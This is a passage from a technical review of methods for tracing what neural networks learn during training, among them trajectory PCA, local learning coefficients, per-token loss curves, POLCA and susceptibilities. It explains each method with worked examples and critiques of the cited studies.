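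The cosines also explain the bends. The PC1 score moves steadily in one direction, while the PC2 score reverses halfway through the walk. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Component k has k − 1 turning points, so higher components look like repeated changes of direction. Plots of one such cosine against another are called Lissajous curves. If we add a constant drift to the walk, PC1 follows the drift and the remaining components behave as before.

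A deterministic path can also produce this shape. Throughout training, the outputs of the two-input network follow one equation with constant rates, yet PC1 rises steadily while PC2 rises and then falls. The turn in PC2 reflects a real overshoot on B, but it doesn't mark the start of a new stage.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also applied PCA to the weights, not the outputs, of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. They found that the components resembled those of a random walk with a large drift. The mathematics is the same for any long list of numbers, but a network's outputs may move less randomly than its weights.

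### Controls for the transient ridge result

Carroll and colleagues discuss this problem and treat the bend as meaningful only because it matches another measurement. They tested each network on sequences with new tasks, which they hadn't used in the PCA. The turning points in PC2 coincided with the lowest loss on these sequences. We would expect this if the network was closest to ridge at that moment, because ridge, unlike dMMSE, works on new tasks.

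The random-walk formula predicts the same shape for every run, but in the experiment the path depended on the number of tasks, M. The loss on new tasks reached its minimum at step 2,570 for M = 16 and at step 14,700 for M = 128. With 362 tasks or more, the networks reached ridge and stayed there. Carroll and colleagues accept that the curves have the general form of distorted Lissajous figures, and base their interpretation on the differences between the curves.

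If the 24 runs were independent random walks from a common starting point, with evenly spaced checkpoints, two shared axes would explain about 7 per cent of the variance, compared with the 27.5 per cent observed. This is a weak test, since networks learning the same task should share some directions anyway. But it shows that the random-walk result for one run can't explain axes that many runs share.

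The curves depended more on the spacing of checkpoints than on the number of probe sequences. Sixteen sequences gave curves resembling those from 512. Carroll and colleagues combined checkpoints at regular intervals with others concentrated early in training. Using only the second group gave similar curves, but using only the regular ones gave noticeably different curves. PCA weights every checkpoint equally, so a period with many checkpoints has more influence on the components, and a pattern that disappears under another reasonable spacing is poor evidence of a stage.

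Another control, which needs no extra training, is to shuffle the changes in output between evenly spaced checkpoints and add them up in the new order. The shuffled path has the same start, end and steps as the real one. If it bends the same way, the bend is weak evidence about the order in which the network learned things.

### Finding stages without PCA

Another way to check a turning point is to use a method that finds stage boundaries without PCA. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that tracks the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the LLC. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d weights, λ is d/2. Each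 weight that has no effect on the loss lowers λ by 1/2, so a lower LLC means a simpler solution.

Hoogland and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling weights near a checkpoint, favouring those with low loss, and measuring how far their average loss exceeds the checkpoint's. They place a stage boundary wherever the curve of estimates across checkpoints levels off. This gave five stages in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights.

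| Training steps | Changes in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Starts to use word position and learns common short phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some attention heads increasingly attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Other heads learn to find an earlier copy of the current token, so the model can continue repeated text |
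| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Hoogland and colleagues found similar boundaries with other random seeds. They set the boundaries using the LLC alone, but they then chose which behaviours to measure and note that they may have missed other changes. They regard the link between the LLC and the changes as preliminary evidence and haven't shown that one causes the other.

Carroll and colleagues used the LLC to explain why a network would approach ridge and then leave it. In Bayesian statistics, a formula by Watanabe gives the approximate cost of a solution after n training examples as

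n × loss + LLC × log n

and the solution with the lower cost is preferred. Suppose dMMSE has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge but an LLC 10 higher. Ridge is then preferred until n reaches about 9,100, because log n grows more slowly than n. If the difference in loss is only 0.005, the switch happens at about 19,800. A larger M brings the losses of the two predictors closer together, so the formula predicts a later switch.

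The measurements support part of this account. The loss difference shrank as M grew, and the estimated LLC of networks that ended near dMMSE rose above ridge's around the values of M where the bend appeared. But this LLC stopped rising above M = 32. The formula also implies that every network should eventually leave ridge, but those trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues also tracked the LLC throughout training. For some of the smaller values of M that showed the bend, it rose sharply around the time the network was closest to ridge. For larger values the rise was weaker or absent, possibly because a general fall in the LLC hid it. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so the formula is at best an analogy for training.

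### Similar paths in many image classifiers

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared far more runs in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, data augmentation, initial weights and other settings, and took 151,407 checkpoints. The architectures ranged from 0.3 million to 43.9 million weights, so the networks have no common weight space, but they all assign probabilities to the same ten classes for the same images.

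Mao and colleagues used a variant called intensive PCA, or InPCA, which starts from distances between predictions. For two networks with probabilities p and q, the distance is

d = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c))

where n runs over the N images and c over the classes. The distance is zero when the predictions are identical. InPCA centres the table of distances and uses its eigenvectors as coordinates. Some eigenvalues can be negative, and differences along those coordinates reduce the distance instead of increasing it. The second coordinate was of this kind for CIFAR-10, so two networks could look far apart in the plot when their predictions were close.

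Three dimensions captured 76 per cent of what Mao and colleagues call explained stress, and 50 dimensions captured 98 per cent. Three dimensions captured 63 per cent on test images, and 84 per cent in a smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. Explained stress is calculated from squared eigenvalues, so we can't compare these figures directly with the 27.5 per cent of variance in the regression experiment.

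The 76 per cent figure would mean little for a single run, because the random-walk formula with ordinary squared distances gives about 92 per cent for three dimensions. It matters because so many runs share the same dimensions. Thousands of independent random walks from a common starting point would move in different directions, and three axes would capture well under 1 per cent. Mao and colleagues saw something similar in the weights of networks that differed only in their initial weights, where the variance explained by a few components fell in proportion to the number of initialisations.

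Part of the similarity in outputs comes from the task. Nearly all the networks begin by giving every class about the same probability, and successful ones end close to the correct labels. Networks could still take different routes between these points. On the shortest route, the predictions for all images improve at the same rate. The networks took another route, and Mao and colleagues suggest that this is because they learn easy images before confusing ones. Three dimensions, built from the shared starting point, the correct labels and average predictions early and late in training, preserved the distances between networks about as well as the first eight dimensions of the original analysis.

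The remaining differences between paths depended mainly on architecture, then on the optimiser and batch size. Mao and colleagues compared networks at equal progress towards the correct labels, so differences in speed didn't affect the comparison. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but got further along it in the same number of steps. Networks that had first learned random labels started from very different predictions but soon joined the usual path.

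To find out why so few dimensions are enough, Mao and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data labelled by a random network. In one dataset, a few input directions had most of the variance, as in many real datasets. In another, all directions had equal variance. When the networks started from nearly uniform predictions, ten dimensions captured 87 per cent for both datasets. With ten different starting points, the figure was still 85 per cent. Mao and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of typical data and the common starting point, though the second dataset shows that unequal variance in the inputs isn't necessary. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) follows up with linear models, whose training is easier to analyse, and argues that the low dimension comes from the task and not from a lack of flexibility in the networks.

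Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) applied InPCA across prompt lengths instead of checkpoints in *Density Estimation with LLMs*, keeping the weights fixed. They gave LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral up to 200 random numbers in a prompt and recorded how the predicted distribution of the next number changed as the prompt grew. Two dimensions captured about 90 per cent of the variation, and the three models followed similar paths. Like Carroll and colleagues, they added known algorithms to the same plot. LLaMA-2's path stayed close to that of kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump at each observed number and sums them. When they fitted the width and shape of the bumps, the algorithm followed the model's path closely. The fitted algorithm therefore describes the predictions well, but a different internal computation could produce the same path.

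## What can be learned from the loss curve of each example?

Researchers can record losses across checkpoints instead of outputs. For a language model, this gives a much smaller table, because each token in the probe set contributes one number per checkpoint instead of one for every word in the vocabulary. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Each row of the table is a checkpoint, and each column is the loss curve of one example. Researchers can run PCA on the table or group tokens with similar curves by clustering the columns.

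*Rho-1* (2024) fits a straight line to each token's losses and groups tokens by whether the fitted loss fell by more than 0.2, rose by more than 0.2, or did neither. It then splits the last group into low and high by whether a token's final loss is below or above the average. This shows which predictions improved but not when, so we can't use it to find which tokens the model learned together.

### Paths that turn when models learn to use repetition

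*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers during training by running one joint PCA on the per-token losses of checkpoints from several models. The losses were measured on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. The paths of models with more than one layer turned sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, meaning the use of earlier text to predict later text. The loss at the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 below the loss at the 50th before this period, and about 0.4 below it afterwards. Induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated text by finding an earlier copy of the current token, appeared at the same time.

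Since PCA makes even a random walk appear to turn, a turn alone is weak evidence. But Olsson and colleagues chose the period using in-context learning measurements, not the PCA plot, and the turn fell inside it. The path of the one-layer model, which can't form induction heads, didn't turn. The evidence is weaker for their large models, which had only 15 checkpoints.

The loss curves of individual tokens show what changed. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the loss on "leys" in a repeated "Dursleys" dropped sharply during this period. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now predicted it again. One new ability can therefore lower the loss on some tokens and raise it on others.

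### One step per token

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, compared the loss curves of one million tokens across five training runs. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent between runs. Clusters of curves would reveal little about what a model learns if the timing of such changes depended mostly on chance. The models also learned frequent tokens earlier.

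Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, fitted a single step to each token's curve. Their main training run used a model with 1.5 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of text. They approximate the loss at step t by

loss(t) ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(s(t − τ))]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Δ is the size of the drop, s is its steepness, and τ is its midpoint, which they call the learning time. The average of the fitted curves closely matched the model's real average loss. It also stayed close when they replaced every token's step with one standard step and kept only the learning times. Many tokens had early learning times and progressively fewer had later ones, so the sum of many sudden steps was a smooth curve.

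The order in which the model learned tokens makes sense. On average, it learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first and code last. It learned tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that needed a long context. Wang and colleagues also used learning times to choose training data. In a smaller model, they gave more weight to texts with many tokens due to be learned in the next stretch of training, and the validation loss fell 11 per cent faster.

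This is good evidence that learning times are useful, but tokens learned at the same time don't necessarily reflect the same skill. A model may learn to close brackets and to spell a surname in the same thousand training steps. The fit also keeps only the largest change in each curve. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns a token when it acquires the last of the regularities the token depends on, so the fit would leave out any progress from the earlier ones. An accurate average doesn't show that each token's curve has only one step, because errors in the individual fits can cancel.

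### Recovering known skills

Clustering whole curves keeps more of this information. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, using synthetic puzzles where they knew which skill each example needed. Each puzzle is a chain of five letters, each with the value 0 or 1. The first letter's value is given, and each later letter has either the same value as the one before it or the opposite value. The model must give the value of one letter, and that letter's position in the chain determines which skill the example needs.

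Chen and colleagues trained a model ten times, each time with a different random mixture of the five skills. They recorded the loss on each of 500 test puzzles at 120 checkpoints per run, which gave 1,200 numbers per puzzle. They then grouped the puzzles by these numbers using k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of group averages. The groups matched the true skills with 61.0 per cent accuracy. The next best method, which clustered a trained model's internal representations of the last token, reached 38.4 per cent. Representations from a model that hadn't trained on the puzzles gave about 25 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five skills.

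The loss curves had an advantage in this comparison because they came from ten training runs and because a loss depends on the correct answer, which the internal representation of a puzzle doesn't include. The varied mixtures probably helped too, because if a model learns two skills together in one run, it may learn them at different times in a run where one is rare. Even so, the method put about four in ten puzzles in the wrong group, possibly because loss curves can't separate two skills if the model learns neither. In another of the paper's experiments, which sampled randomly from an unbalanced dataset, accuracy on four of the five skills was still near 50 per cent, or chance level, after 6,000 steps.

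### Why plain curves mix skills together

Each of those puzzles had one label, but predicting a token in ordinary text may require several skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls a token monogenic if one skill determines how well a model predicts it, and polygenic if several do, borrowing the terms from genetics. Michaud, Liu and colleagues compared losses on about 10 million tokens across Pythia models, a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, not counting embeddings. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but more often it improved at several sizes, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic.

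These curves plot loss against model size rather than checkpoint, but the problem for clustering is the same. If a token needs skills P and Q, its curve may resemble neither those of tokens that need only P nor those of tokens that need only Q. Michaud and colleagues caution that distinguishing tokens that need one skill from tokens that need several assumes that models learn separate skills that add up, when learning may be continuous. A sharp drop could also be noise, because they had only one training run for each size.

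Plain loss curves also can't separate two skills that a model learns at the same time. The tokens for both skills have similar curves, so a clustering algorithm will group them together no matter how many checkpoints it has.

Michaud and colleagues also clustered tokens by their gradients instead of their loss curves. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, they computed the gradient of each token's loss, scaled it to length 1, and grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions. The dot products of these gradients form a kind of tangent kernel, computed from losses instead of outputs. Many of the 400 clusters had a clear theme, including one of different numbers that each continued a counting sequence. Clustering by gradient can separate skills that a model learned at the same time, but it still puts each token in only one cluster,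 so it doesn't solve the polygenic problem.

### How POLCA splits a loss curve

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to deal with both problems. POLCA divides each token's loss change into parts, one for each of several directions in weight space. It extends Loss Change Allocation, by Lan and colleagues, which divides the average loss change among individual weights. If different skills depend on movement in different directions, a token that needs two skills can belong to one cluster along the first direction and to another along the second.

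POLCA gets its directions from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves along the corresponding eigenvector.

1. At the first checkpoint, compute the k Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. At each later checkpoint, remove the directions already in the list from the Hessian, then add the top k eigenvectors of what remains. After T checkpoints, the list has Tk directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another.
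2. For each token, each direction and each pair of consecutive checkpoints, estimate how much of the loss change came from movement along that direction.
3. Add up these changes from the start of training to get a projected loss curve for each token and direction.
4. Discard every direction along which the average projected loss rose over the whole of training.
5. For each remaining direction, discard the tokens whose projected loss rose, and cluster the curves of the rest.

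Step 2 uses a Taylor approximation. Let θₜ be the weights at checkpoint t, b one of the directions, and m = b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) the distance the weights moved along b. Let gₜ(x) be the gradient of the loss on token x. The first-order part of the loss change is

(b · gₜ(x)) × m

which is the slope along b times the distance moved. For a single step between checkpoints, the list of these values over all tokens is a functional mode, since it shows which losses rise and fall together when the weights move along b.

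The slope may change during the move, so POLCA adds a second-order correction, ½ λₜ(x, b) m². Here λₜ(x, b) = bᵀHₜ(x)b is the curvature along b of the loss on x, and Hₜ(x) is the Hessian of that loss. Computing this separately for every token would be expensive. Kangaslahti and colleagues instead start from λₜ(X, b), the same curvature for the loss on the whole dataset X, and scale it by how much the token's gradient changed compared with the dataset's gradient:

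λₜ(x, b) ≈ λₜ(X, b) × [b · (gₜ₊₁(x) − gₜ(x))] / [b · (gₜ₊₁(X) − gₜ(X))]

(The formula in their main text has losses where this one has gradients. Their appendix derives the version with gradients, which must be the intended one, because a loss is a single number and has no component along b.)

When the estimate for the whole dataset is accurate, λₜ(X, b) × m is about equal to the denominator, and the two parts together simplify to m times the average of the token's slopes at the two checkpoints. The derivation assumes that b is also an eigenvector of each token's own Hessian, which Kangaslahti and colleagues say is unlikely. The fraction could also become very large if the dataset's gradient along b hardly changes. In their arithmetic experiment, the correction made little difference on average.

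Training often makes the weights jump back and forth along the directions with the sharpest curvature, without much progress. With a learning rate of 1, this would happen in the two-weight network along the direction that changes both weights equally. Step 4 is meant to remove such directions. For the clustering in step 5, Kangaslahti and colleagues use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. It sets the number of clusters automatically and leaves out isolated points as outliers.

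### The two-input network again

In the two-weight network, moving along the top Hessian eigenvector changes both weights equally, and moving along the other eigenvector changes them by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the checkpoints are very close together, the first-order term is enough to split the loss on B exactly.

| Time t | Part from equal changes | Part from opposite changes | Loss on B |
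|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.069 | −0.027 | 0.042 |
| 1 | +0.122 | −0.066 | 0.056 |
| 2 | +0.147 | −0.117 | 0.031 |
| 4 | +0.150 | −0.145 | 0.005 |

Over the whole of training, movement along the first direction raised the loss on B by 0.15, and movement along the second lowered it by 0.15. The loss on A fell from 1 to 0. Movement along the first direction accounted for 0.65 of that drop, and movement along the second for 0.35.

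POLCA would keep both directions, because the average projected loss of A and B falls along each. But it would drop B from the first direction, because B's projected loss rises there. The clusters would then not show that the changes that lowered A's loss also raised B's.

### What counts as a hidden breakthrough

Kangaslahti and colleagues look for sudden changes in the projected curves that the ordinary loss curve hides. For a curve f and a time gap D, they define the breakthrough as the step t that maximises

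[f(t + D) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − D)]

A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if this step, averaged over the cluster's tokens, comes after the ordinary loss curve flattens.

For a falling loss, the formula finds the end of a breakthrough, although they describe it as finding the start. Suppose the loss drops steadily from 1 to 0 between steps 1,000 and 1,100, and D is 100. The expression is −1 at step 1,000 and +1 at step 1,100, so the formula picks 1,100. A drop that begins before the ordinary curve flattens can therefore count as hidden if it ends afterwards.

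A more serious weakness is that the definition sets no minimum size for the change. Every curve has a step where the expression is largest, even if the curve is flat apart from noise. The maximum in a noisy curve could fall anywhere in training, so a cluster of such curves could easily have a late average. A stricter definition would also require the change to be larger than the normal variation between checkpoints.

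### Grammar clusters in Wikipedia text

For the English experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with 40 million weights on Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. They tracked 12,600 validation tokens every 200 steps. Of 30 directions, they discarded 4 because the average projected loss rose, and 22 of the other 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. (The reported settings don't quite fit together, because one new direction every 750 steps would give only about 18 directions in 14,000 steps.)

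One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction separated appositives, which are noun phrases that rename the noun before them, from similar noun phrases such as items in a list, and the projected losses of these two clusters moved in opposite directions. For many clusters, the loss changed suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss curve stayed smooth. When Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered the ordinary curves instead, they found only breakthroughs very early in training and one fairly simple skill, completing nouns that consist of several tokens.

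To label a cluster, a program tagged each token and the three before it by part of speech. For each of the four positions, it found the smallest set of tags that covered 70 per cent of the cluster. A label counted as simple if it needed at most two tags. For example, if 70 per cent of the tokens came right after a comma, the label would be "one token after punctuation". Kangaslahti and colleagues then refined the labels by hand, using the most frequent tokens and the ten examples closest to the cluster's most typical member.

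A random group of tokens probably wouldn't pass this test. Each cluster had at least 300 tokens, and a random group that large would have roughly the same mix of tags as the whole text, where two tags are unlikely to cover 70 per cent of tokens. But a cluster could pass even if predicting its tokens didn't require a shared skill. Models learn frequent tokens early, and many frequent tokens are punctuation marks or short words such as "the". Grouping tokens by when their losses fall could therefore produce a cluster of mostly commas, even if the model predicts those commas in different ways.

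To interpret 22 out of 26 directions, we would need to know how many clusters pass the same test when they come from random directions or ordinary loss curves. Kangaslahti and colleagues compared POLCA's directions with random ones only in the arithmetic experiment. The rule also counts a direction if just one of its clusters passes, and it doesn't check how many similar tokens are outside the cluster. But it can also miss real skills because, as Kangaslahti and colleagues point out, part-of-speech tags can't describe many of the things a language model learns. The other four directions may therefore have meaningful clusters too.

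The labels refined by hand are less certain than the count. "Appositive" describes a relationship between phrases, which the tags don't record, and Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are hard to verify automatically. Ten examples from the centre of a cluster are also weak evidence about the hundreds further out. A better test would be to give the label to someone who hadn't seen the cluster and ask them to pick its members from a mixed list.

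Removing tokens in step 5 also affects what we can learn from the clusters. On average, this step discarded 6,655.5 of the 12,600 tokens per direction (53 per cent). We would expect to lose about half if movement along a direction affected tokens only randomly, so passing the filter is weak evidence that a token depends on that direction. The filter also keeps only curves that end lower than they started, so the overall fall in a cluster is not a finding, though the timing and shape of the fall could be.

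It also removes many of the trade-offs that make per-example losses interesting. For example, POLCA could drop a token like "Mrs Potter" if that token's loss stayed higher along the direction that improved "Dursleys". Clustering all the tokens, including those whose loss rose, would show which predictions became worse as others improved.

Even a perfect set of labels would depend on the chosen directions. Thirty directions cover only a tiny part of a 40-million-dimensional space, so the projected losses don't have to add up to the whole change in loss. A single direction can also mix several skills, and the directions that matter for one skill may change during training. Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice of directions an open question. They also expect POLCA to be harder to use on larger models, because Hessian eigenvectors take a lot of compute and the method needs frequent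 checkpoints.

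## What do susceptibilities reveal about a language model?

Loss curves need many checkpoints, and POLCA also needs a choice of directions in weight space. Susceptibilities need neither.

Physicists can learn about the inside of a magnetic material by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring how much the material's magnetisation changes. The change per unit of field is the material's susceptibility. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to language models. They ask how one component of the network, such as an attention head, would respond to a small change in the data, such as giving one token in one context slightly more weight.

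### From a change in the data to a covariance

Retraining a model after every change to the data would cost far too much. Baker and colleagues avoid this by studying a probability distribution over weights near the checkpoint, called the localized posterior. The probability of a set of weights w is proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where w* is the checkpoint, L(w) is the average loss, and ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from the checkpoint. The number nβ sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and γ sets how strongly it favours weights close to w*.

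To draw samples from this distribution, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. Each step changes the weights by

−(ε/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × noise

where ε is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of text, and the noise is a fresh list of random numbers. The gradient lowers the loss, the next term pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint, and the noise stops them from settling. After enough steps, the weights visited along the way are approximately a sample from the localized posterior. Baker and colleagues regard the quality of this approximation as their main limitation, and *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that in a large model the usual settings move each weight by several times its own size.

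Next, they choose an observable, which is a quantity to measure for each component. They sample the component's weights while holding all other weights at their checkpoint values, and record φ(w), the amount by which the average loss exceeds its value at the checkpoint.

Now suppose we shift a small fraction h of the weight in the data to the token y after the context x. If ℓ is the loss on that token, the average loss becomes (1 − h)L + hℓ. Up to a constant, this multiplies the probability of each w by exp(−nβh(ℓ − L)), which is about 1 − nβh(ℓ − L) when h is small. The average of φ then changes by −nβh times the covariance of φ and ℓ − L. Dividing by nβh gives the per-token susceptibility:

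χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The right-hand side uses only the original data, so one set of samples per component is enough to estimate that component's response to any number of tokens. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) uses a related covariance between the losses on two examples.

### Positive and negative values

A negative susceptibility means that when changes to the component raise the overall loss, they tend to raise the loss on this token even more. Baker and colleagues conclude that the component helps predict the token, which they call expression. They read a positive value as suppression, meaning the component makes the token less likely, perhaps by predicting a different one.

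The case for suppression is weaker because the formula subtracts the average loss, so a token can have a positive susceptibility when its loss merely rises less than average.

The two-weight network from earlier shows this. Once it has fitted A and B, treat each weight as a component. Moving w₁ by a small amount a raises the loss on A by 9a²/16 and the loss on B by a²/16, so the average rises by 5a²/16. The susceptibility of w₁ is negative for A and positive for B, even though moving w₁ makes both predictions worse. For w₂ the signs are reversed. Up to a common positive factor, the susceptibilities are:

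| Input | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 |

This table is a small response matrix. For a language model, the matrix has one row for each token in its context and one column for each component. The SVD writes this matrix as a sum of terms, each pairing a list of values over tokens with a list of values over components. Our example needs only one term, which pairs the contrast between A and B with the contrast between w₁ and w₂. The list over tokens is a functional mode, and the list over components shows which parts of the network respond to it. This is an advantage over trajectory PCA and loss curves, which find patterns over inputs but don't connect them to parts of the network.

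### The induction circuit in a small model

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages of training. The model has eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Earlier studies had identified its induction circuit, the heads that work together to continue repeated text. The circuit consists of two induction heads in the second layer and three heads in the first, two that attend to the previous token and one that attends to the current token.

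Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each subset of the Pile, a large collection of text that includes code, patents, legal opinions and mathematics problems. They estimated every head's susceptibility to every token, using four SGLD runs with 100 draws each. They then standardised each column of the resulting matrix and ran PCA separately on the two layers.

| Component | Variance in first layer | Variance in second layer | Main pattern over tokens |
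|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeated text and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| PC2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against repeated text |
| PC3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly closing brackets |

PC2 matched the induction circuit, with positive loadings on all five heads in the circuit and negative loadings on the other eleven. The repeated text consisted of induction patterns, in which a token follows another because the same pair appeared earlier, although it follows that token at most 5 per cent of the time in general. These tokens had negative scores on PC2. A negative score times a positive loading is a negative susceptibility, so compared with the other heads, the circuit expresses induction patterns.

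The match held in four models trained from different random seeds. There are 127 ways to split eight heads into two groups, so PC2 is unlikely to have picked out the right group in both layers of all four models by chance. The components also changed little when Baker and colleagues redrew the tokens ten times. PC3 is less clear. Ablation experiments, which switch heads off, had already identified three of the five heads with positive loadings as helping to match brackets, but the token pattern varied between layers.

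PC2 explains a tiny share of the total variance because PC1 explains so much, but it explains about 39 per cent of the remainder in the first layer and 45 per cent in the second. Baker and colleagues interpret PC1 as evidence that the model has learned where words begin and end, but it may come partly from how they estimate the covariance. PC1 also has similar loadings on every head, so it doesn't distinguish between heads.

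The covariance formula requires the average of ℓ − L. Baker and colleagues compute this average from samples in which all the network's weights move, but compute the other averages from samples in which only one head's weights move. This mismatch adds a term to each susceptibility: the head's average φ times the difference between the averages of ℓ − L under the two kinds of sampling. If moving the whole network changes token losses much more than moving one head does, this term ranks the tokens in nearly the same order for every head, which is the pattern in PC1. The term would also be positive for a token whose prediction depends heavily on the whole network, which is almost the opposite of suppression. PC2 is less affected by this term because it depends on differences between heads.

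Another check compared susceptibilities for single tokens with those for whole datasets. In theory, a head's average susceptibility over a dataset's tokens should be ten times its response when the data shifts 10 per cent towards that dataset. The fitted slope was 9.79, and the correlation was 0.958.

A token's susceptibilities also depend on its context. For one first-layer head, the token "to" had positive susceptibilities in ordinary sentences and negative ones when it was part of a command for typesetting mathematics.

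### How the pattern forms during training

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker et al., 2025) follows the same model through training. At four checkpoints, it computes 16 susceptibilities, one per head, for each of about 260,000 tokens. It then plots the tokens with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep close neighbours together when placing points in two or three dimensions, and colours them by type.

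At step 900, the types were mostly mixed. Induction patterns still hadn't separated from other tokens at step 9,000, but they had by step 17,500. This fits Hoogland and colleagues' account, in which heads learn to find earlier copies of the current token between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Wang and colleagues chose the four checkpoints to match Hoogland and colleagues' stages, so the plots aren't independent evidence for the boundaries. In a finer series of checkpoints, the average susceptibility for induction patterns began to change slowly around step 2,000, and the change sped up shortly before step 10,000.

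The plots also showed a group of spacing tokens that nobody had looked for in this model. These tokens, mostly spaces that follow other spaces, had separated from the rest by step 9,000. At the end of training, tokens further from the main body tended to have more spaces before them, and some had hundreds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, perhaps using many heads, but they don't know how. Their tokenizer may have contributed by producing many separate space tokens.

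The final arrangement of tokens was similar in all four seeds, although the induction heads differed between models. They were the seventh and eighth heads of the second layer in one model, and only the first head in another. A description in terms of tokens can therefore stay the same when a description in terms of heads changes. However, the spacing tokens separated from the main body during training in only two of the four models, and Wang and colleagues didn't study why.

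UMAP can make groups look more separate than they are, and distances across a plot can be misleading. Wang and colleagues redrew the plots with neighbourhoods ranging from 15 tokens to the equivalent of 8,000, and ignored patterns that didn't appear in all of them. They also confirmed without UMAP that induction patterns separate. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the share of these tokens' variance along PC2 rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. The evidence for the spacing group is weaker, because the group doesn't stand out in a plot of the first three principal components. It may depend on later components, but confirming this would require a way to find groups in the full set of susceptibilities.

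### Why similar continuations get similar responses

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, provide such a method, along with a theory of why groups should form. The theory starts with the text, not the network. Imagine a table of q(y|x), the probability that token y follows context x, with a column for every context of a given length. Its SVD is

q(y|x) = Σ_α s_α v_α(x) u_α(y)

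Each term combines a pattern over contexts, v_α, with a pattern over next tokens, u_α, and has strength s_α. Gordon and colleagues, following Chen and Murfet, call these terms modes of the data distribution. Data modes describe regularities in text that exist whether or not anyone trains a network, so they aren't functional modes.

The propensity of a context-token pair (x, y) is v_α(x)u_β(y). It measures how strongly the pair fits context pattern α combined with next-token pattern β. The two patterns can come from different modes.

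Gordon and colleagues give an example with three equally common contexts, all of which end in a full stop. After the first, the next token is always a capitalised word. After the second, it is always a new line. After the third, either can follow, and we can set the chances to be equal. The data then have two modes. Mode 1 treats all contexts and both next tokens alike. Mode 2 contrasts the first context with the second, and capitalised words with new lines. The propensities are:

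| Context and next token | v₁u₁ | v₂u₂ | v₁u₂ | v₂u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, capitalised word | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Second, new line | 0.71 | 0.87 | −0.71 | −0.87 |
| Third, capitalised word | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Third, new line | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |

The third context has no propensity for v₂u₂, because it doesn't help to decide between the two next tokens.

To connect propensities to susceptibilities, we can apply the same patterns to the losses.

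1. Once we add enough patterns to complete each set, we can write any table over contexts and next tokens as a weighted sum of the products v_α(x)u_β(y). For the losses, this gives ℓ(xy) = Σ_αβ v_α(x)u_β(y)Φ_αβ(w), where Φ_αβ depends on the weights but not on the pair.
2. The average loss L is a sum of the terms s_αΦ_αα, so it is the same for every pair.
3. Putting both into the covariance formula gives

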